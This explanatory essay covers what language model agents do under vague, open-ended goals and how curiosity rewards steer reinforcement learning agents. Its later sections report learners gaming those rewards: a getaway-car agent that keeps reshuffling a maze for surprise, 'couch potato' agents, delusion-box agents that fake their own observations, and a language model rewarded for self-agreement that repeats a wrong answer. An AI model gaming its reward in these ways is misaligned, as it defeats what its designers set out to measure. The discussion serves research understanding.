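# What underspecified open-ended goals lead language model agents to actually do

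## What is an underspecified open-ended goal, and what fills the gap it leaves?

An underspecified open-ended goal is an instruction to an AI agent that many different outcomes would satisfy and that has no finishing point. An agent told to "do what you want" follows the instruction whether it spends the day writing a novel or does nothing, so there is nothing to check. By contrast, an agent told to "fix this failing test" has a clear finishing point. A test is a short program that checks whether other code works, so the agent edits the code and reruns the test until it passes, and anyone can see whether it succeeded.

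Such goals matter more as people use agents for work like scientific research. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues describe a move from tasks with a clear result to tasks in which the agent has to work out what counts as success. Some researchers have also begun to give agents nearly empty instructions to see what they do.

### How a language model becomes an agent

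A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers spend weeks or months training the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and it learns the patterns in them. In post-training, they adapt the model to its intended use. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct.

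Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, point out that this kind of training produces models that solve well-defined problems. The model they used had probably never been trained to propose a task, which "do what you want" requires.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, acts on that text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines a language model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. Tools can include a web browser, a command line or controls for a simulated body. The scaffold also supplies the system prompt, the standing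 instructions that come before everything else the model reads.

According to Willison, a goal implies a condition for ending the loop. An open-ended goal removes that condition, but experimenters have still had to build scaffolds that prompt agents "left alone" to continue. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) used a scaffold that starts a new cycle whenever the model finishes a response, with that response as input. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours and found that the model frequently ended its turn and waited for a user. Their scaffold replied each time with an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

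Long runs create another difficulty because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide that Anthropic publishes for developers, warns that recall gets less accurate as the context fills, even before it reaches the limit. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Another is persistent memory, in which the agent writes notes to files outside the context and reads them back after the scaffold has cleared everything else. Cloos and colleagues found compaction insufficient. After a few hours their agents grew less active and often fell into idle loops, so the scaffold cleared the context every hour and kept only the agents' notes.

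### Vague goals and endless goals

"Underspecified" and "open-ended" are easy to run together, because "do what you want" is both.

A goal is underspecified when it leaves open which of many outcomes would satisfy it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a task description into its goal, its context (which files or sources to use) and its constraints (what the agent may not touch). Any of these can be missing or ambiguous, with several reasonable readings. One task is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the task is to give a suitable summary. The version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what the agent should produce from it.

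Each of those vague requests still has an intended task, and Huang and colleagues score the agent against it. The agent can guess the task, perhaps wrongly, or ask. "Do what you want" has no intended task, so there is nothing to guess. Many real instructions fall in between. For example, a person who asks for a random act of kindness has no particular act in mind but would recognise a bad one.

A goal is open-ended when more can always be done. Nachkov and colleagues apply the term to environments with no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective. The first goal in the AI Village, a project where the public can watch several agents use computers and a shared chat, was to "raise as much money for charity as you can". The agents had raised $300 after about a week, but no sum would have completed the goal. They had to choose a charity and a method themselves, but they could judge those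 choices by the total raised. This makes the goal much less vague than "do what you want". "Do something kind" is very vague but not open-ended, because a single kind act completes it.

Researchers also use "open-ended" in a narrower technical sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to some observer. Learnable means that seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. Flicking at random through television channels fails the definition because, although each channel may be new to the viewer, the earlier ones don't help predict the next. An agent with an open-ended goal can also fail the definition, for example by building the same small program over and over.

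### From no task to a measure without a limit

Real prompts differ a good deal in how much they leave open, and the most open give no task at all. Szeider's system prompt tells the agent "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also describes the agent as designed for continuous exploration and says it must choose for itself what to explore, which already suggests a theme. Most of the island agents of Cloos and colleagues had a file describing them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things. For five further runs, the researchers removed that file and cut their own instructions down to the location of the agent's workspace, the fact that the workspace persisted between sessions, and the address of the world's manual. Those instructions are nearly as open as a prompt can be, though the memory files still came with directions for filling them in.

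Other prompts ask the agent to choose a goal. They are narrower than they look, because an agent that does nothing has failed to comply. AI Digest, which runs the Village, has used several versions. The headline of the August 2025 version, AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, is about as permissive as such a prompt can be. That October, AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) ruled out goals that involved creating documents or spreadsheets, or tracking supposed software bugs. It explained that the agents had lately been making a lot of documents and reporting a lot of bugs, so the restrictions are also evidence of what the agents did without them. In December, AI Digest (2025) asked the agents to drop their previous goals for something entirely new, and suggested that they also empty their email inboxes. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) urged them not to sleep, wait or monitor.

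A theme narrows the field further. Nachkov and colleagues give the example "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment", which sets a direction and asks for as much as possible but gives no way to measure how much has been achieved. The full prompt in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) was more definite than its title, which reads like a theme. It asked the agents to work together to perform as many and as wonderful acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. The recipients were supposed to be varied, and an act counted only once its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents therefore had a count, a rule for counting and a deadline, and only "wonderful" had no measure. This prompt belongs near the far end of the scale, beside the charity goal, where goals have a measure but no limit. Anyone explaining what the agents did that week has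 to consider the count as well as the vagueness.

### Reward, and its absence

Machine learning has an older way of dealing with agents that have no clear task. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links states to actions, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

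Usually the designer defines an extrinsic reward for a particular task, such as the score in a game or the distance to a target. An intrinsic reward comes from the learner's own state, for instance from how badly it predicted what it has just observed. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who does mathematics homework out of interest and a classmate who does it for the grade. A learner can also receive a weighted sum of the two rewards.

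An agent with only an intrinsic reward has no task in the ordinary sense, but the reward still ranks everything the agent might do, and the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards whatever ranks higher. If the agent is rewarded for surprise, the designer can predict what will attract it, including some things the designer would rather it ignored.

A deployed language model normally has no such signal. As Amayuelas and colleagues stress, its weights stay fixed while it acts, and only the text in its context changes. Reinforcement learning may well have shaped those weights during training, but it stopped when training ended. A user's thanks or a score on a web page reaches the model as more text, which can change what it writes next, but no algorithm adjusts the weights to obtain more thanks or higher scores. The same is true of a system prompt that describes the agent as curious. Amayuelas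 and colleagues leave open whether computation over the context could serve some of the functions of learning. Even if it can, the set-up doesn't specify what the model should learn. Without a task or a reward to rank the options, something else must determine what the agent does.

### What settles the choice instead

One candidate is the model's prior, which is what its training makes it likely to produce before it has seen anything of the situation. When Nachkov and colleagues let a small model set its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. These are stock programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choice to how common they are in training data. Szeider gave six models the same prompt and found that what they took up differed strongly from model to model, which he also attributes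 mainly to training.

Even seemingly incidental wording in a prompt can affect what an agent does. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues looked through the files around it only if a single sentence in the system prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

What an agent does also depends on the affordances of its surroundings, the actions that a setting makes possible or easy. Szeider's agents could affect the outside world only by storing notes and sending messages to an operator, so they could do little besides reflect and write. The island held twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and agents there unsurprisingly built towers. Even the order of a list can matter. In a game where players choose which potion to learn to make, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that most models picked the first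 potion on the menu more often than people did, although GPT-5 showed no such bias and Qwen3 32B favoured later options. In the Village, the surroundings also include other agents and sometimes members of the public who make suggestions in the chat.

Finally, an agent with persistent memory acts on its own earlier notes. Nachkov and colleagues saw their agent propose a task it had already done because it hadn't recorded doing it. Tasks varied most when the agent stored each task together with the action taken and the outcome. Old notes can also carry an old goal forward, which may be why AI Digest told the agents to write the change into their memory when it asked for something entirely new in December 2025. The model, prompt and environment all shape the notes, but the notes can also preserve chance differences between runs. Cloos and colleagues started thirteen agents from identical conditions,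 and one of them recorded early on that jumping was useless for climbing. That agent never got onto a raised platform, while the other twelve learned to jump onto them.

Measuring how much each influence contributes means changing one while holding the others fixed, which is difficult. Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference in the range of activities when they removed the curious persona and most of their own system prompt. This is evidence against the wording being the main cause, though only five agents ran this way, and their memory files still contained instructions to record techniques and mark hypotheses. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 markedly narrowed the range, but each of those models ran in its own company's coding assistant, so much of the scaffold changed too. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem, on tasks with a known answer, by running each of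 five models in each of four scaffolds. The same change of scaffold made one model succeed more often and another less often, so a model's tendency in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

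## What does a learning agent do when curiosity is its only reward?

An intrinsic reward ranks an agent's options even when there is no task, so its formula helps predict what the agent will do. Researchers have written such formulas since about 1990, usually under the name "curiosity". A small difference in the formula can determine whether an agent explores a whole maze or stays in front of a television.

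### The main intrinsic rewards

The simplest reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has now been in a state. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent seeks out states it has rarely visited. Counting works badly when the agent sees a screen of pixels, because almost no screen repeats exactly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a substitute from 2016 called the pseudo-count, which infers a number of visits from how much a statistical model's probability for an observation changes after the model sees it once more.

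In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as ‖ŝ − s′‖, the distance between the predicted state ŝ and the state s′ that follows. If the model gives probabilities instead, the usual measure is surprise, −log₂ p(s′), in bits. An outcome the model gave a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one it gave a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. With either measure, the agent goes where its predictions fail, which is often somewhere new.

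Predicting every pixel is hard, and most pixels don't matter. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues had a network, φ, turn each observation into a short list of numbers, called features. They trained it to identify, from φ(s) and φ(s′), the action the agent took between the two observations. This is the reverse of predicting what an action will do, so the results are called inverse-dynamics features. Training preserves whatever helps to identify the action, such as the position of the agent's own character, and can discard the rest, such as clouds drifting past. The reward is the squared error in predicting the next features, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

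Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks and doesn't involve predicting the future. One network, f, has random weights that never change. The other, f̂, is trained to match f's output on the observations the agent has met. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write the reward for an observation s′ as ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖². Because f̂ matches f closely on familiar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones, the reward is a rough measure of how rarely the agent has met an observation.

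Information gain rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. The agent starts with a probability q(h) for each hypothesis h about how the world works, and an observation changes these to p(h). The reward is the sum over all hypotheses of p(h) log₂[p(h)/q(h)]. If four hypotheses are equally likely and an observation rules out two of them, the agent earns 1 bit. It earns nothing for rolling a die it already knows is fair, whatever number comes up. Hou and colleagues note that this reward takes a lot of computation in large environments, because the agent needs probabilities for whole models of the world.

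In a second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber rewarded learning progress instead of prediction error. In the one-step version, the reward is e(before) − e(after), the model's error on what it has just observed minus its error on the same observation after training on it. The agent goes where its predictions are improving, so it should stop seeking out both what it can already predict and what it can't learn. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) credits the idea to Schmidhuber and to later work by Kaplan and Oudeyer. Schmidhuber also developed a broader version, compression progress, in which the agent gets more reward the faster it finds shorter descriptions of its own history.

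Empowerment measures an agent's control over what it observes, instead of its learning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the maximum of I(A; S′) over all probability distributions for choosing A, where A is a sequence of actions of fixed length and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing S′ reduces uncertainty about A. Empowerment is 2 bits if four moves lead to four different rooms, because the agent's room identifies the move, and 0 if all four lead to the same room. An agent with this reward heads for positions where its choices have more effect on what it observes.

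Amayuelas and colleagues use a stricter definition of curiosity, which requires a predictive model that learns from the current interaction, a reward based on the model's improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. Learning progress fits this definition, but visit counts and empowerment don't.

### Playing games without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) was the first large test of agents with no reward except curiosity. It covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two simulated robots. The agents saw only pixels, and their reward was the squared error in predicting features of the next frame. The researchers used game scores only for evaluation.

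They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can give away part of the task. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can get a high score. Without the signal, dying just sends the agent back to the start of the game. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with features from an untrained random network. In Breakout, the player scores points by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern to predict, so an agent that seeks prediction errors keeps hitting bricks. When the researchers ran 2,048 copies of Mario in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant with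 eight joints learned something like walking. In Pong, the researchers put curiosity-driven agents on both sides. Neither was rewarded for winning, and their rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

Random play is easy to beat, but it is still odd that agents learned to raise a score they never received. Burda and colleagues suggest this happens because game designers lead players through a sequence of new challenges, so a player who keeps finding new things is usually making progress. Curiosity can do worse than random play, as it did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, when novelty and score don't go together or the agent explores inefficiently. Even when they do go together, curiosity isn't always enough. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) says curiosity can replace the score in simpler environments like Atari but not in harder games, and uses it to search for interesting stretches of play instead.

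A high score can also give a false impression of how well an agent explores. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. Each re-entry moved the banks to random places, and the agent couldn't predict where they would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. The agent had found a way to keep creating surprises, which is close to reward hacking.

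### The noisy television

The usual example of this problem is a television that shows random static, so it is known as the noisy TV problem. An agent that seeks prediction errors has a reason to watch the static forever, because it will never learn to predict the next image.

It arises because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, so more experience can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience the learner gets. An unexplored corridor (epistemic) and static (aleatoric) both produce large errors. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) explain in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that unlimited experience reduces average surprise only to the entropy of the outcome, which is the average surprise of a perfect model.

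The same experience can earn an agent different amounts depending on whether the reward is surprise or progress. Suppose a television shows one of 16 equally likely pictures whenever the agent looks. Even a perfect model can give each picture a probability of only 1/16, so every look carries −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits of surprise. A corridor also carries 4 bits on the first visit, but the model learns its layout, and the surprise falls to 2 bits on the second visit, 1 on the third and 0.5 on the fourth. The progress from a visit is how much it lowers the surprise of the next one. The first visit to the corridor therefore earns 4 − 2 = 2 bits of progress, while a look at the television earns 4 − 4 = 0.

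| Next visit to the corridor | Surprise: corridor | Surprise: television | Surprise-seeker picks | Progress: corridor | Progress: television | Progress-seeker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | either | 2 | 0 | corridor |
| Second | 2 | 4 | television | 1 | 0 | corridor |
| Third | 1 | 4 | television | 0.5 | 0 | corridor |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 4 | television | 0.25, if surprise keeps halving | 0 | corridor |

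The surprise-seeker might enter the corridor once by chance, but then it goes to the television and stays there. The progress-seeker keeps visiting the corridor for smaller and smaller rewards until it can learn more somewhere else. In the table, both agents know in advance what a visit will yield. In practice, a progress-seeker would have to look at the television a few times to find out that its predictions weren't improving.

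Burda and colleagues built a version of this thought experiment. Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal in the farthest one. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually did. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently with enough training. Because these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, the experiment tests how much a television distracts an agent from a task, not what an agent with only curiosity would do.

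### Who holds the remote control?

In that maze, the agent could change the television's channel. Other noise, such as a wall of flickering static, is unaffected by what the agent does. Inverse-dynamics features can filter out the wall but not the television with a remote control, because they are learned by guessing which action the agent took from what it observed before and after.

Suppose the agent is facing the wall of static. Between frames, both the agent's view and the static may change. The change of view helps to identify the agent's action, because turning left shifts the picture differently from walking forward. The static doesn't help, because it changes whatever the agent does. Training therefore doesn't favor features that encode the static, and anything missing from the features can't cause an error in predicting them.

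If the agent has a remote control that changes the screen to a random picture, a new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the features have to encode something about the picture. The agent can't predict the features of the next picture because that picture is random, so every press earns another reward.

Two experiments found that agents with inverse-dynamics features explore poorly when one of their actions produces random observations. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Without this action, agents with inverse-dynamics features explored better than agents that predicted raw pixels, but when the action was available, the noise trapped the inverse-dynamics agents. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions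 and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent visited 91% of the bins, but only 13% after they added an action that froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers.

Random network distillation is less vulnerable to a television that repeats its pictures, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture. An agent watching a television with 16 pictures would soon learn all 16 outputs and stop earning rewards there. But it could keep earning rewards from a television that never repeats itself, since there is always another unfamiliar picture. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent that had to find a red box in a 3D maze. The agent carried its television with it and could watch fresh white noise at any time. An agent with no curiosity reward did better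 than one with random network distillation.

A television showing static in one fixed room falls between these cases, since the agent can't trigger the static but can choose to go and look at it.

### Remedies

Most remedies try to reward only the epistemic part of the prediction error, which is the part the agent could reduce by learning more. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a model to predict both the next observation and how much that observation would vary, then subtracted the predicted variance from the squared error. This worked in the versions of Mario and Space Invaders that trapped the other agents. In Bank Heist, it led the car to cover more of the maze but earn a lower score.

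Le and colleagues instead store past surprises in a memory and reward only surprises that the memory can't reconstruct. In their maze, adding the memory improved random network distillation by around 25%, to an average of 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent with no curiosity reward averaged 0.85.

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a die. Someone who bets on six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have landed on a number from one to five, which explains the loss to anyone who understands the game. Their method learns to represent the hidden cause of each outcome and rewards the agent for the prediction error that remains once that cause is known. A second part of the training keeps the representation from including what the agent could have predicted beforehand. Otherwise the representation could copy the outcome,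 leaving no error to reward.

A reward for learning progress should keep an agent away from noise without any of this machinery, as the table suggests, but learning progress is hard to measure. Bhaskara and Wang tested several rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the agent's model predicted the learnable half, averaging over five runs.

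| What guided the agent | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction errors had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measure that rests on a single observation. Another, simpler problem is that training on a random pattern makes the model slightly better at that pattern, which counts as progress even though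 it doesn't help with the next one.

Their own method, in the last row, trains a second network to predict how much error will remain on each cell after learning, and subtracts that prediction from the current error. The result is promising, but the grid had no walls, so moving at random was an unusually good strategy. They also haven't tested the method in a larger environment yet.

In Learning Progress Monitoring, Hou and colleagues use a second network differently, training it to estimate the expected error of the model's previous version. The reward is g(o, a) − ε, where g is the second network, o is the current observation, a is the action and ε is the current model's error on a logarithmic scale. For static, the expected earlier error and the current error are the same on average, so the reward averages about zero. Comparing the current error with an expected error, rather than a single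 earlier measurement, removes some of the noise that affected the one-step version.

They tested their agent in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 reachable positions, using only intrinsic rewards and averaging over ten runs. The agent visited 1,434 positions when the middle room had a wall of static, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Both figures were the highest of any method tested. Its reported average implies that it visited about 1,269 positions without noise, slightly fewer than the best rival's 1,276. Across all three versions, it visited 7.6% more positions than the next-best method.

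The trade-off was clearer in the valley with the car. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 77% of the bins, while several rivals covered about 90%. With noise, it still covered 67%, more than any of them. So the method seems to explore somewhat less in a predictable world but resist noise better, although the car results come from only five runs.

Random network distillation remains a common point of comparison, and noise can distract it even without a remote control. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms with a goal in one corner (*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, 2025). In one of the other rooms, they added a coordinate to the agent's observations and gave it a new random value at every step. The agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent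 trained only to reach the goal, and kept doing so after it had found the goal.

The goal-conditioned agent learns a representation in which a state lies close to those that tend to follow it, and moves towards states that resemble its goal. As it explores, places that don't lead to the goal come to resemble the goal less, so the agent moves on. It is therefore a different kind of agent rather than a curious agent made resistant to noise. The agent with random network distillation also had a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its curiosity reward, so the result shows noise distracting an agent from a task. The effect was fairly mild, as noise reduced that agent's success rate by about 11% and the goal-conditioned agent's by about 8%.

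Related representations may also help agents that have no goal. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded based on how states follow one another in time covered every state of a 256 by 256 grid, even though part of the grid showed random colours.

### What remains unsolved

Hou and colleagues still describe exploration with noise as an open problem. A learner has to observe something for a while before it can tell static from a pattern it hasn't learned yet, and it may waste much of its early experience this way. Most of the tests use noise that researchers added, such as static or unrelated photographs, which may be easier to recognise than real-world randomness.

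Whether a process counts as noise also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model, or one that sees only part of its surroundings, may find a perfectly regular process unpredictable. A reward for prediction error then traps the agent just as static would. A reward for progress can instead lead the agent away from something that a better model, or the same model later on, could have learned. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of limited capacity, a reasonable view if the model isn't going to improve.

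Learnable things can also be useless. Bastankhah and colleagues added a dimension to their maze that the agent could move through freely but that was irrelevant to reaching the goal. The agent with random network distillation explored about 65% of the enlarged space, while the goal-conditioned agent explored 40%. This isn't a mistake for an agent with no goal, because nothing in its reward makes one part of the space matter more than another.

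Even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly may miss the most informative experience available. Viteri and colleagues prove this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must first choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play leaves this unknown but keeps the display on, with digits that the agent can control and colours that change at random. The agent already knows the display's rules, so it has nothing to learn from the digits or colours.

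An agent that maximises surprise or empowerment still chooses play, at least if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. So does an agent that maximises a visit-count bonus over 64 steps or more. The display never stops producing observations that are varied, unpredictable and partly under the agent's control, which is what these rewards measure.

An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect if later rewards count for less. If all rewards count equally over unlimited time, inspection loses its advantage, because a long enough silence makes a future alarm so improbable that the agent's average uncertainty vanishes in either mode. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that always favours better exploration, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

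Finally, rewards for novelty and for prediction error both fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings, as Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards for learning progress also tend to fade. When Hou and colleagues ran their agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, its intrinsic reward gradually declined until the agent entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps, and then rose sharply. With no unfamiliar regions left, the reward would have stayed near zero and given the agent little reason to prefer one action to another.

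## How do learners game a curiosity or novelty reward?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a signal without doing what its designer meant it to measure. Learners can hack an intrinsic reward even though no outside judge assigns it, because a designer still chose its formula as a measurable proxy for exploration or understanding, and the learner has some control over the formula's inputs. The learner influences what it observes, so it can stay wherever the reward is high, as the getaway car in Bank Heist did when it kept re-entering its maze and moving the banks around. In some designs, the learner also produces what the formula scores. For example, a language model rewarded for agreeing with itself can raise its score by giving the same wrong answer every time.

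### Skulls, doorways and marked walls

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the game's score plus a novelty reward. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often took risks such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges.

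The novelty reward, random network distillation, shrinks for any kind of observation that the agent meets often. One possible explanation, according to Burda and colleagues, is that safe observations soon pile up in the training data, while being in mid-air above a skull takes good timing, so such moments stay rare and keep producing reward. If this is right, the agent wasn't responding to noise, because the encounters really were rare. However, the reward doesn't measure whether a hard-to-reach observation is worth reaching.

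The reward still helped agents explore despite this habit. Agents with no access to the score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. But agents also wasted keys in pursuit of nearby novelty. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To open the last two doors, agents must save keys instead of using them on doors that are easier to find, and they rarely did.

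For comparison, the researchers rewarded an agent for its errors in predicting features of the next frame. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through. Its prediction errors there stayed high and kept earning reward, which is a form of the noisy-TV problem. The agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for random network distillation.

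*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) calls an agent a "couch potato" if it gets instant reward from actions with hard-to-predict consequences. In the paper's 3D mazes, agents could mark walls with a gadget, and an agent rewarded for prediction error kept marking a wall instead of exploring. The marks were too complicated for the agent's model to predict, even though they weren't random.

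One remedy is to store observations in a memory and reward a new one only if a network estimates that it is more than a certain number of steps from everything stored. Walking to a distant room then earns a reward, but marking a wall doesn't, because the marked wall is only one step from an observation already in memory.

### The delusion box

A couch potato influences its observations through the world, but Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent that can choose them directly. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agent designs. All four plan perfectly and consider every world that a computer program could describe, which no real computer could do.

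| What the agent's score depends on | What it programs the box to show |
|---|---|
| Reward that arrives with its observations | The highest possible reward, forever |
| Signs that it has reached a goal | Those signs, whether or not it has reached the goal |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Something constant, which is easy to predict |
| Knowledge gained from its observations | Nothing for long, because it learns nothing from its own pictures |

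The knowledge-seeker has no reason to stay in the box. A picture it programmed would appear in every world it considers possible, so seeing the picture rules out none of those worlds and the agent gets no reward.

The first version of the knowledge-seeking agent assumed a world without randomness, where the agent finds something unpredictable only because it doesn't yet know enough. In a random world, an agent that seeks surprise could toss a coin forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore rewards the agent for expected information gain.

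A coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads illustrates the difference. The first toss has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, which shifts the agent's beliefs slightly and gives it 0.08 bits of information. It has a 1/4 chance of landing tails, which shows that the coin is fair and gives the agent 1 bit. The average gain is 0.31 bits. After a tail, every further toss still carries 1 bit of surprise but no information, so the agent has no reason to keep tossing. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

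These proofs are about agents with exact probabilities. A practical agent has to estimate its information gain, usually with a neural network, so it could be drawn to places where the estimate is wrong.

### Novelty search and numbers without a limit

Novelty can also guide an evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of candidates, such as controllers for a simulated robot, and makes slightly altered copies of the ones that score best. The obvious score for a robot in a maze is how close it ends up to the exit, but this fails in a deceptive maze, where the corridors that point towards the exit are dead ends and the real route first leads away from it.

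In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) scored controllers for maze robots by how far each one's behaviour was from earlier behaviours, and ignored the exit. A behaviour was the robot's final position. The score is ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the new behaviour and the μᵢ are its k nearest neighbours among stored behaviours and the current population. When many robots finish in the same dead end, they score badly because they are close together, so the search moves elsewhere. In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40.

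The walls helped by limiting where the robot could go. The score behaves differently when part of the description has no upper limit. We can see this by setting k to 2 and comparing a robot's final position in a 10-metre corridor with the number of times it has spun around.

| Round | Earlier positions (metres) | Best score for a new position | Earlier spins | Next spins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
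| 1 | 0, 5, 10 | 2.5 | 10, 20, 30 | 40 | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 |
| 2 | every 2.5 | 1.25 | 10 to 40, in tens | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | every 1.25 | 0.625 | 10 to 50, in tens | 60 | 15 |

As the corridor fills up, the best score available for reaching a new position halves each round. Spinning ten more times always earns 15, because a larger count is always new. Bigger jumps earn even more, so going straight from 60 spins to 160 earns (100 + 110)/2 = 105, the average distance from the earlier counts of 60 and 50. If the designer describes each run by both its position and its spin count, the search will soon favour robots that spin.

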